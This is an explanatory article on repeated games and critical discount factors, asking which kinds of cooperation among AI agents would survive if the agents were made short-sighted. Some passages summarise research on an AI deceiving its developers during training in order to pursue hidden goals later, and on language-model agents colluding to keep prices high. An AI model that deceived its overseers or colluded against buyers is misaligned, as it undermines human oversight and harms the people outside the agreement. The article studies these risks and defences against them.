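# Which kinds of beneficial cooperation need patience and which do not

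## Repeated games, patience and the proposal to make AI agents short-sighted

In game theory, a repeated game is a game in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before. Economists and biologists use repeated games to explain why agents with different interests often cooperate without a contract or a court. An agent that cheats today may find nobody willing to deal with it tomorrow. This explanation works only for agents that care about the future. Other kinds of cooperation seem to require much less patience. For example, drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road, and each has a reason to do so even if they care only about the current trip.

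The difference has a practical use in AI safety, where some researchers have proposed making AI agents myopic, so that they give little or no weight to anything beyond a short horizon. Suppose that two agents work for different principals (the people or organisations they act for) and have an understanding that each lends the other spare computing capacity at busy times. Another two agents exchange invoices in a format that both happen to use. A third group is debugging a program for a single principal, and one member is about to spend an hour on documentation that will help only with next week's work. In the extreme case, where agents care only about the present step, which of these useful joint activities would stop?

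### Games and their equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, including any concern for others' welfare. It need not be money. When players repeat an interaction, that interaction is called the stage game. A game is one-shot if the players meet once, with no later round in which anyone can respond.

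A stage equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium of the stage game, is a set of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. It need not be a good outcome. In a social dilemma, individual incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could reach together. The better outcome is not an equilibrium, because at least one player would gain by deviating from it. A coordination game has several stage equilibria, and the difficulty is getting all the players to the same one.

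Four small games for two players cover most of the ground.

| Game | Payoffs | Stage equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 3 each. One defects: 5 to the defector, 0 to the other. Both defect: 1 each. | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag: 4 each. Hunting hare: 3, whatever the other does. Hunting stag alone: 0. | Both hunt stag; both hunt hare |
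| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the first player's favourite: 2 and 1. Both choose the second player's favourite: 1 and 2. Choices differ: 0 each. | Either match |
| Pure coordination | Choices match: 1 each. Choices differ: 0 each. | Either match |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The loan of computing capacity has the same structure if the lender loses something by lending, but less than the borrower gains. In any single round, each agent does best by borrowing and not lending.

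The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt stag, neither wants to switch, because a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who doubts the other can hunt hare and be sure of getting 3, and if both have doubts, both end up with hares.

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Two companies' agents face the same problem when they must settle on one data format and each company prefers its own. In a pure coordination game, the players have no such disagreement because every match is equally good. This is the simplest common-payoff game, a game in which all players receive the same payoff. Players with identical interests can still fail to match. If both toss a coin to choose, they match only half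 the time, yet neither can do better by changing alone.

### Repetition and the discount factor

A repeated game needs a rule for adding up payoffs that arrive at different times. The usual rule relies on a discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away gets the weight δ², a payoff three rounds away δ³, and so on. A player who expects u₀ now, u₁ next round and u₂ after that values the whole stream at

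u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With δ = 0, it is worth 3, because only the present round counts.

The δ in this formula can also be the probability that the interaction continues after each round. If the players do not mind waiting, the second round takes place with probability δ and the third with probability δ², so the expected total is again u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …. An agent that is indifferent to delay but unsure of meeting its partner again has the same incentives as one that is sure of the next meeting but discounts it. If an agent both discounts the next round and is unsure it will happen, the two numbers multiply, so a weight of 0.99 and a 0.8 chance of continuing give an effective δ of about 0.79. When δ is only the probability of continuing, 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, which is ten at δ = 0.9 and two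 at δ = 0.5.

So δ depends on the relationship as well as the agent. Even an agent with a very long horizon has a low effective δ towards a stranger it will probably never meet again. The pace of interaction also matters, because patience here means a high discount factor *per round*. If an agent values tomorrow's payoff at 0.9 of today's and deals with its partner ten times a day, its discount factor per round is about 0.99.

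Uncertainty about when the game will end also helps sustain cooperation. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because neither can respond afterwards. Since both will then defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note that anecdotes and experiments both point to cooperation when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation they consider is that each player allows for a small chance that the other isn't simply maximising their own payoff, which gives both players a reason to protect their reputations.

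### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The theorem is stated in terms of each player's minimax level, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it makes its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that level is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. In the stag hunt it is 3, because a player can always get at least 3 by hunting hares.

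According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play over many rounds that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on them.

In the oldest proof, everyone keeps to the agreed pattern until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to its minimax level forever. A patient player loses more from this punishment than it can gain from deviating for one round. The threat is the proof's weak point, because punishing forever may also hurt the punishers, and once the deviation has happened they may prefer to let it go.

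Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (games repeated without end), avoided this with a milder punishment. After a deviation, everyone reverts to a stage equilibrium for the rest of the game. The threat is credible because, by definition, no player can gain by being the only one to deviate from a stage equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for ever. At δ = 0.9, a player who keeps cooperating gets a total worth 30. A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 9 after discounting, for a total of 14. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so cooperation breaks down. However, Friedman's method reaches only outcomes that are better for everyone than some stage equilibrium, and this can be a smaller set than the folk theorem covers.

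Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to make harsher punishments credible for players who do not discount at all. The other players punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain, and anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. This may not work when players discount, because each successive punishment may have to be more severe. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem for two players by having each keep the other's payoff down for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the agreed pattern. With three or more players, those who carried out the punishment receive a reward afterwards. This requires payoffs to vary independently enough that the players can reward one without rewarding all, which is impossible if, for example, everyone always receives the same payoff.

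The patience needed for cooperation depends on the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes possible at a critical discount factor of δ = 1/2, below which defection in every round is the only equilibrium. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves an approximate version of the folk theorem for language models that guide the play of many clients, again provided that δ is large enough.

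The theorem identifies which outcomes patient players can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach. Defection in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma however high δ is. The outcomes it covers also need not be fair. If the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which the first player defects while the second cooperates, their average payoffs are 4 and 1.5. Both are above 1, so patient players can sustain this arrangement as well.

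The outcomes also need not be good for anyone outside the game. Suppose the players are two sellers instead of two prisoners, and that cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. The sellers' payoffs can have the same structure as the prisoners', but the table leaves out the buyers, who pay the high price. The same punishment that keeps two agents lending each other computing capacity also keeps two sellers from undercutting each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as cooperative behaviour that is undesired, so it differs from other cooperation only in being undesired.

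### The case for short-sighted agents, and its cost

One reason to want myopic agents is to avoid deception. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by the alignment researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later. An AI system with unwanted goals might behave well during training, at some cost to those goals, so that its developers leave it unchanged and it can pursue them afterwards. The essay's toy example is a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that looks ahead doesn't press it. Not pressing stands for deception here, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, as an agent that gives no weight to the future should. They add that myopic agents will defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

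Xu and Hubinger do not think that myopia is a complete solution. An agent might reason that its predecessors think as it does, so if it refrains from pressing the button, they will have refrained too. It then gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 10, both within its own episode. They also warn that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted reasoning. The basic idea has nonetheless been used in training methods. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward to keep agents from learning undesired multi-step plans that humans might fail to detect.

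The other reason to make AI agents short-sighted is to prevent collusion. Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count collusion among the three main ways systems of many AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. If patience sustains harmful agreements, removing it should undo them. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) turns this idea into a test for collusion, which repeats the learning process with a very low discount factor and a severely shortened memory to see whether prices fall. Since the test changes both at once, a fall would not show which of them had kept prices up. Idowu and colleagues list limits on planning horizons among the possible sanctions for agents caught colluding. They also discuss one-shot interaction, changing identities and shuffling agents between groups. Several of these measures lower the effective δ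 between two agents without changing either agent's preferences, because they make the two less likely to meet and recognise each other again.

Making agents short-sighted could also prevent useful agreements, because these can depend on patience too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices against each other. Patient pairs charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while myopic pairs charged roughly the competitive price. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a donation game in which agents decide whether to help one another. Across discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, most models cooperated more when the factor was higher, which gives future payoffs more weight. The pattern was clearest in models built for step-by-step reasoning, though each setting was averaged over only five runs. In the pricing experiment,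 the prompt set the agents' horizon, so the result concerns models that were instructed to be short-sighted, and models trained to be short-sighted may behave differently.

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they list could harm legitimate cooperation. Sanctions on every form of coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately, and restrictions on communication hinder honest joint work along with collusion. Myopia has a further drawback that the folk theorem does not cover. Patience supports deterrence, where an agent forgoes a gain now because others would respond later, but it also supports foresight, where an agent accepts a loss now for a later benefit that does not depend on how others respond. The agent with the documentation to write faces no retaliation and has no reputation at stake. It only needs to give some weight to next week's work, or to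 receive a reward today that stands in for the later benefit.

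## How to tell whether an instance of cooperation needs patience

A short calculation shows whether an arrangement needs patience, and how much, by comparing what a player gains by breaking it once with what the player loses afterwards. For example, two agents that lend each other computing capacity would stop if neither cared about the next round, but two agents that use the same invoice format would keep using it.

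### The critical discount factor

Suppose everyone cooperates in every round until somebody deviates. The others notice the deviation immediately, punish from the next round onwards and never stop. For each player, let v be the payoff per round while everyone cooperates, d the highest payoff the player can get in one round by deviating while the others cooperate, and p the payoff per round while the others punish. Assume that p is less than v, so punishment is worse than cooperation.

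A player who always cooperates gets v + δv + δ²v + …, which adds up to v/(1−δ). A player who deviates gets d now and p in every later round, which is worth d + δp/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

v/(1−δ) ≥ d + δp/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives v ≥ (1−δ)d + δp, and rearranging gives δ(d−p) ≥ d−v. If d is greater than v, the player therefore cooperates only when δ is at least

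δ* = (d−v)/(d−p).

If d is no greater than v, a player gains nothing by deviating, so the inequality holds at every δ and δ* is 0. Players can have different thresholds, and all of them must be met, so the arrangement's critical discount factor is the largest one. Checking a deviation in the first round is enough, because a player who has cooperated for ten rounds faces the same choice as one who has just started. The calculation also assumes that the players would carry out the punishment, which is safe if the punishment is a stage equilibrium, as in Friedman's method.

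So δ* is zero exactly when the cooperative outcome is a stage equilibrium. In a stage equilibrium, no player's d is greater than their v. In any other outcome, at least one player's d is greater than their v, and that player's threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The threshold δ* is the gain from cheating, d−v, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round, v−p. When the gain and the loss are equal, δ* is 1/2.

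### The four example games

In the prisoner's dilemma, v is 3, d is 5 and p is 1. The gain from cheating is 2 and the loss per round is also 2, so δ* = 2/4 = 1/2.

The good outcomes of the other three games need no patience, so δ* is 0 in each. A hunter who abandons the stag gets 3 instead of 4. In the battle of the sexes, even the player who likes the outcome less gets 0 instead of 1 by deviating. In the pure coordination game, a player who breaks a match gets 0 instead of 1.

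An outcome can have a threshold of zero without being good, as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and hunting hares in the stag hunt both do. Different outcomes of the same game can also have different thresholds. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so that each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. The player due to get 0 could defect and get 1, after which both would defect for ever. Taking turns is worth 5δ/(1−δ²) to that player and deviating is worth 1/(1−δ), so turn-taking can be sustained if δ is at least 1/4. Its average payoff is lower than that of mutual cooperation (2.5 per round instead of 3), but players who meet this threshold can sustain it even if they are too impatient for mutual cooperation.

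### Small temptations and different punishments

Cooperation needs patience to varying degrees. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 3.1 instead of 5, the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma would be 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. Even an agent that expected only a one-in-ten chance of meeting its partner again would cooperate. An agent with δ = 0.1 resists any temptation up to a ninth of what it would lose in each later round. With δ = 0.5 it resists a temptation as large as that loss, and with δ = 0.9 one nine times as large. Requiring agents to be somewhat short-sighted would therefore remove the arrangements with large temptations and leave those with small ones. The models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperated more at higher discount factors are consistent with this, though three discount factors are too few to locate a model's threshold.

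The threshold also depends on the punishment. The punishment used so far, in which a single defection ends cooperation permanently, is called grim trigger. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder. Against it, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from cooperating throughout. This defection is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 under grim trigger.

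Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, report a similar spread for their laboratory prisoner's dilemma, which had payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation from δ = 0.35. Strategies that respond to a lone defection by cooperating with the same probability, whichever player defected, need a δ of about 0.65.

A mild punishment may be unable to sustain cooperation, however patient the players are. In a donation game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Under grim trigger, a player who stops paying gains c immediately and loses b−c in each later round, so δ* = c/b. Win-stay lose-shift is a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. It punishes a deviation with only one round of mutual defection, which raises the threshold to c/(b−c). When b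 is twice c, grim trigger needs a discount factor of 1/2, while win-stay lose-shift needs 1, which rules out any player who discounts the future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies the same game with learning agents that remember only the previous round, and at that ratio it also finds a stable region only for grim trigger.

At a ratio of 4, however, win-stay lose-shift is stable when agents are patient and rarely make random exploratory moves, while grim trigger becomes unstable under those conditions. This is probably because a random move can restart cooperation, so a patient agent would rather keep offering to cooperate than keep punishing. Patience can therefore weaken some threats of punishment even though it makes cooperation more valuable.

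Harsher punishment lowers the threshold δ*, because a lower p makes its denominator larger. If players in the prisoner's dilemma could hold a cheater to −5 per round, δ* would fall from 1/2 to 1/5, and at −95 it would be 1/50. The numerator stays the same, so δ* never reaches zero while d is greater than v. Punishment also cannot push a player below their minimax level. In the original game, mutual defection already holds a cheater to that level, so no punishment can sustain mutual cooperation when δ is below 1/2. A penalty that arrives in the same round, such as an automatic fine, reduces d itself. If it reduces d to v or below, the arrangement no longer needs patience.

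### Why only stage equilibria survive at δ = 0

The formula covers one kind of arrangement, but players could use far more complicated strategies, with rewards, temporary punishments and rules that depend on the history, which is the complete record of play so far. None of this helps players who give the future no weight (δ = 0). In every equilibrium of the repeated game, they play a stage equilibrium after every history.

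To see why, take any set of strategies that is an equilibrium after every history, and pick one history. The strategies prescribe an action, or probabilities over several actions, for each player in the next round. If these prescriptions were not a stage equilibrium, some player could get a higher payoff in that round by switching to another action, given what the others are about to do. The switch might bring severe punishment later, but at δ = 0 later payoffs have no weight, so the player would still gain. This contradicts the assumption that the strategies are an equilibrium after that history. The prescriptions must therefore be a stage equilibrium, and the same argument applies to every other history.

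Conversely, any rule that picks a stage equilibrium after each history is an equilibrium at δ = 0, even if the choice depends on the past. A couple who care only about tonight can still alternate between their favourite evenings, because each wants to match the other whichever evening it is. But they can't use their shared history to make either of them accept a sacrifice.

The words "after every history" matter because a plain Nash equilibrium of the repeated game requires only that no player would want to change strategy at the start. At δ = 0 this constrains only the first round, since later payoffs have no weight at that point. A plain Nash equilibrium can also rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, uses this weaker standard in one of its proofs and notes that the threat need not be credible.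 The stronger standard is the right one for a myopic agent that decides afresh in each round.

### A test with a language model

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a version of this result for agents that learn. Suppose every player predicts the others' next move and chooses the action that has the highest payoff in that round given the prediction. If the players also learn to predict one another accurately, they eventually play a stage equilibrium in every round. The result does not specify which one.

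Kang then ran five repeated games between two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B. The copies could not send messages and saw only the record of play. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75 after every round. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

In the one-step method, the model had to predict the other player's move and then choose the best action for itself in the current round. The longer-sighted method was a planner. The model picked from a list the strategy its opponent seemed to be using, and a program then simulated future rounds to find the best strategy against it. In a third condition, the model chose an action directly with its reasoning switched off.

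A permissive measure counts a late round as a success if it matches either a stage equilibrium or the cooperative path. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count. The one-step method and the planner scored 100% on this measure in all five games. Direct choice scored 100% in four games but 0% in the fifth, a market with goods of uncertain quality.

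Kang then set a harder task, in which the prompt described one cooperative strategy and Kang told each agent there to strongly expect the other to follow it. The score was the share of late rounds in which both agents' actions matched the specified path.

| Game | Cooperative path | Temptation to deviate | δ* | One-step method | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the same option, constantly or in turns | None | 0 | 0% | 100% |
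| Promotions | Two brands take turns to cut prices | The brand at the regular price gets 0 instead of −1 | 0.16 | 0% | 100% |
| Lemons | Seller supplies high quality and buyer buys | Seller gets 4 instead of 3 | 0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Either gets 5 instead of 3 | 0.4 | 0% | 99.5% |
| Samaritan's dilemma | Helper helps and recipient works | Recipient gets 0 instead of −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 99.5% |

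Direct choice also scored 0% in every game.

The same calculation applies in less tidy cases. In the lemons game, only the seller is tempted, so only the seller's threshold matters. In the promotions game, the threat of going back to cutting prices together for ever would sustain turn-taking if δ is at least 0.25. Kang instead uses a price war that costs each brand 2 per round for two rounds, after which the brands resume taking turns. This punishment is harsher but shorter, and it lowers the threshold to 0.16.

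The Samaritan's dilemma is odder because returning to its only stage equilibrium would reward the recipient for shirking. In that equilibrium the helper helps and the recipient shirks, which gives the recipient 0, compared with −1 on the "cooperative" path. The punishment is instead for the helper to withhold help permanently, which holds the recipient to −2. Helping would give the helper 2 in the current round instead of 1, and it keeps punishing only because giving in would bring permanent shirking. The helper therefore also needs a δ of at least 1/2 to make the threat credible. The arrangement benefits the helper but leaves the recipient worse off, so patience in these games can support outcomes that one side would not welcome.

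For the prisoner's dilemma and the lemons game, Kang calculated the thresholds for permanent punishment, but the strategies in the experiment retaliated for three rounds and then forgave. This difference barely changes the thresholds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps defecting during the retaliation gives up 3 in each of three rounds for an immediate gain of 2, which raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.42. All the thresholds are well below the 0.75 chance of another round, so the agents had enough to lose in future rounds to make cooperation worthwhile in every game.

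In four of the games, the incentives explain why the one-step method fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that looks only at the current round and thinks its partner will cooperate expects 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The seller, the recipient and the brand at the regular price are in the same position.

### The failure in the battle of the sexes

The battle of the sexes does not fit this explanation. Its threshold is zero, and an agent that expects its partner to follow the specified path does best by following it too, even if it considers only the current round. Yet the one-step method scored 0% here as well. Kang calls the game a degenerate case when calculating the thresholds, but treats its result, like the others, as evidence of the limits of myopic reasoning.

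The meaning of the 0% depends on which path was the target. Kang lists three possibilities for this game (always choosing the first option, always choosing the second, and alternating between them) but does not say which one the prompt specified. If the target was a single option, the score would be 0% if every pair had settled on the other option, even though those pairs would have coordinated successfully.

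If the target was alternation, settling on one option doesn't explain the score of 0%. Each round is scored separately, so a pair that always chose the same option would match an alternating path about half the time. To score 0%, every pair would have to alternate in the opposite order, or choose different options whenever the target was a match. Either would be a failure to predict or coordinate, not a refusal to accept a short-term loss.

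The planner beat the one-step method by 100 percentage points in a game where looking ahead gives no extra reason to cooperate, so something other than its longer horizon must have helped, and it may have affected the results in the other four games too. One possible reason is that the model chose the action itself under the one-step method, while under the planner it only named the opponent's strategy and a program did the optimising. Running the same planner with its horizon cut to one round would separate this effect from that of the longer horizon, but it was not among the three methods Kang compared.

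The near-perfect scores also depended on favourable conditions. When Kang hid the payoffs and let each agent see only noisy observations of its own, the planner followed the specified path in 73% to 79% of late rounds, depending on the game. The one-step method did so in 0% to 15%.

The experiment therefore gives the theory modest support. The results in all four games with temptations, including the prisoner's dilemma and the lemons game, matched what the thresholds imply, but the battle of the sexes shows that the same score can arise without a temptation. Kang also tested only one model and, as in the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, made it short-sighted through the prompt rather than through training.

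### What the threshold does not measure

A low threshold means that agents have no reason to leave a good outcome once they reach it, but they may still fail to reach it. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. The chance of another round was 0.8, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.35. People playing the model cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat with it once before the game. The payoffs and the discount factor were the same in both conditions, so δ* cannot explain the difference. The model cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of its games, with or without chat, which suggests that the chat mainly changed what people expected or intended.

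The same gap appears when agents share a goal. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a game with a common payoff looks like a single planner's problem, but solving it that way doesn't show which of several equally good joint plans each agent will pick. Agents can also get stuck in a convention that is worse for everyone, even when the better one has a threshold of zero.

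The formula also assumes that players receive the benefits of cooperation in the same round they cooperate. If writing documentation lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, the agent needs a δ of at least 1/3 for writing it to be worthwhile, even though nobody would punish it for not writing.

Finally, the result depends on whether the payoffs include any concern for others. By definition payoffs should include it, but experimenters usually know only the points or money at stake. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma values a point for the other half as much as a point for itself. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5, defecting against a cooperator 5 and mutual defection 1.5, so the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/7. If each values the other's points two thirds as much as its own, mutual cooperation and defecting against a cooperator are both worth 5,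 and the threshold is zero.

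## Cooperation that depends on future punishment or reward

The main arrangements with a critical discount factor above zero are exchanged favours, public goods, one-sided trust and reputation. They differ in who faces the temptation to defect and how large it is.

### Exchanged favours

Two agents that lend each other computing capacity are exchanging favours. If each lends in every round, and with each loan the lender loses c and the borrower gains b, this is the donation game, with its threshold of c/b.

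Favours seldom come in such neat pairs. Suppose instead that the agents take turns, one lending in this round and the other in the next. The agent whose turn it is can refuse and get 0 from then on, or lend and get −c + δb − δ²c + …. Lending is better whenever δ is above c/b, the same threshold as before, but δ now covers the wait between granting a favour and getting one back, which may be long.

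The threshold rises further when agents rarely need loans. If each agent needs a loan in only a fraction m of rounds, the lender pays c now to preserve an arrangement worth m(b−c) in each later round. Lending is worthwhile only if δ is at least c/(c + m(b−c)). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1/4 when both agents need a loan every round, and about 0.77 when each needs a loan in one round out of ten.

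Both sides face the temptation, and an agent with δ = 0 accepts every loan but never makes one that costs it anything.

### Public goods

In a public goods game, n players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of r, between 1 and n, and all n players share it equally, including those who gave nothing. A code library has roughly this structure if every company's agent uses it and any of those agents could maintain it.

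If everyone contributes, each player gets back r and has paid 1, so v = r − 1. A player who keeps their 1 while the others contribute gets a share of a smaller pot, so d = r(n−1)/n. If everyone stops contributing, each gets p = 0. The gain from free-riding is

d − v = r(n−1)/n − (r−1) = (n−r)/n,

and dividing it by d − p gives

δ* = (n−r)/(r(n−1)).

For r = 2, the threshold is 2/6 = 1/3 with four players and 8/18 = 4/9 with ten. It rises as the group grows but never exceeds 1/r, which is 1/2 in this case. So in theory, large groups don't need extreme patience. They have more difficulty meeting the formula's assumptions. Everybody must notice a single missing contribution, which in the group of ten lowers each player's return by only 0.2. Everybody must then stop contributing, which hurts the nine who contributed as well as the one who did not.

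A short-sighted player contributes nothing, because each 1 put in returns only r/n to the contributor. Whether the others can still cooperate depends on how many such players there are. Suppose that m of the n players are patient, ignore the known free-riders and punish only one another. The same calculation gives them a threshold of (n−r)/(r(m−1)). With r = 2 and four players, one permanent free-rider raises the threshold for the other three from 1/3 to 1/2. A second free-rider ends cooperation, since the remaining two would each put in 1 and get exactly 1 back.

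The threat can also come from a shared resource that free-riding may degrade. In one of the models in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, the pot's multiplier is r_A while the resource is healthy and a lower r_B once it has degraded. Each free-rider adds to the risk of degradation, and the resource recovers only if everybody in the group contributes. Contributing in both states is stable if the group size is below r_A + δ(r_A − r_B), provided that δ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. For a group of five with multipliers of 4 and 2, δ must exceed 1/2. Players contribute partly to protect the resource, so this case mixes deterrence with foresight.

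### One-sided trust

In many exchanges, such as Kang's lemons game, only one side can cheat. A seller who earns 3 per round by dealing honestly, 4 by cheating once and 0 after losing the buyer will stay honest only if their discount factor is at least 1/4, so a short-sighted seller cheats at the first opportunity. The buyer doesn't need to be patient, because buying from an honest seller is already better than not buying.

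The buyer can be a different person each time, as long as each new buyer knows how the seller treated the earlier ones. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) study games in which some players stay for good and others play once and leave. Players who leave after one round cannot be rewarded or punished later, so they always choose what is best for them in that round, given what they expect the others to do. If the long-lived players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that meets this condition and gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. They may achieve less if the arrangement requires them to randomise and others see only the resulting action, because nobody can then check that they randomised as promised.

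The condition permits honest trade but rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between a long-lived player and a stream of newcomers, because each newcomer does better by defecting, however patient the long-lived player is. A market in which every buying agent is myopic could therefore still have honest sellers, but an exchange of favours between a patient agent and a myopic one would fail.

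Cleaner fish and their larger "client" fish are a natural example of a partnership in which only one side is tempted to cheat. Cleaners eat the clients' parasites but would rather eat their mucus, which counts as cheating. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, and their responses make cheating less profitable. *Helping in humans and other animals* reports experimental evidence for several such responses, including punishment, switching to another cleaner and effects on the cleaner's reputation.

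### Reputation among changing partners

Reputation lets players who may never meet again punish one another through third parties. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also gives a threshold for this. In its model, each player in a large population has a good or bad mark. Under a rule known as image scoring, helping someone earns a good mark and refusing earns a bad one. Players help partners with good marks and refuse those with bad ones, but they see a partner's mark only with probability q and otherwise assume it is good.

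A player who refuses to help saves c now. In the next encounter, the new partner sees the bad mark with probability q and withholds b. Helping is therefore the better choice if δqb is greater than c, or

δq > c/b.

In this condition, more information can make up for less patience, and vice versa, within limits. With c = 1 and b = 4, δ must exceed 1/4 if everyone sees the mark and 1/2 if half of them do. If only one partner in five sees it, δq cannot reach 1/4, so no amount of patience is enough. Measures that hide agents' identities or shuffle agents between groups would work by lowering q.

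Image scoring is flawed because it gives a bad mark to a player who refuses to help a cheat. Eight better combinations of rule and strategy, known as the leading eight, treat such a refusal as justified. When marks are almost always visible, all eight can sustain cooperation if δ is greater than c/b.

A myopic agent in this population never helps, because helping leaves it worse off now and it doesn't value the future benefits of a good reputation. It therefore readily refuses to help partners with bad marks, so it can help enforce a reputation system even though it has no reason to earn a good reputation itself.

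### Experiments with blue jays

Biologists have tested the role of patience most directly in blue jays, which strongly prefer food now to food later. Clements and Stephens (1995) found that jays readily cooperated in a mutualistic game, in which cheating brought no gain, but not in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

This failure may have occurred because the birds gave too little weight to later food, or because their partners did not punish defection and reward cooperation. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied both factors. They put eight pairs of jays in adjoining compartments, where each bird chose by hopping to one of two perches. One bird in each pair chose freely, while the other followed lights that made it play either tit-for-tat or constant defection. The free bird got 4 food pellets for mutual cooperation, 6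 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 under both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

The experimenters varied the effect of delay by either delivering the food after every play or holding it in a transparent box until the end of a run of four plays. In a preliminary test with six jays, holding food back this way had made the birds more willing to wait for a larger reward, provided the choices came in quick succession. Before each treatment, the free bird played a game that rewarded cooperation until it cooperated at least 80% of the time on two consecutive days. It then played the prisoner's dilemma for about 1,000 free choices. Every bird went through all four combinations of partner and delivery.

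Against a partner that always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether food came after every play or accumulated. With a tit-for-tat partner and food after every play, three of the eight birds kept cooperating and the other five gradually stopped. Cooperation stayed high and stable only with a tit-for-tat partner and accumulated food. The test for this combined effect gave p = 0.03, which is moderate evidence from eight birds.

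The difference came mostly from how often birds returned to cooperation after defecting. After mutual defection, they cooperated next time in 39% of cases with accumulated food and about 23% without it. After defecting against a cooperating partner, they did so in 64% and 38% of cases, respectively. A bird that kept to the average responses Stephens and colleagues recorded would cooperate in roughly 64% of plays against tit-for-tat with accumulated food and 41% without it.

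Stephens and colleagues interpret accumulation as a way of reducing discounting, which is plausible given how steeply animals discount. They cite estimates that the first second of delay can cut the value of food by as much as half. At that rate, food from the next play, at least five seconds away, would have a weight below the threshold of 1/2.

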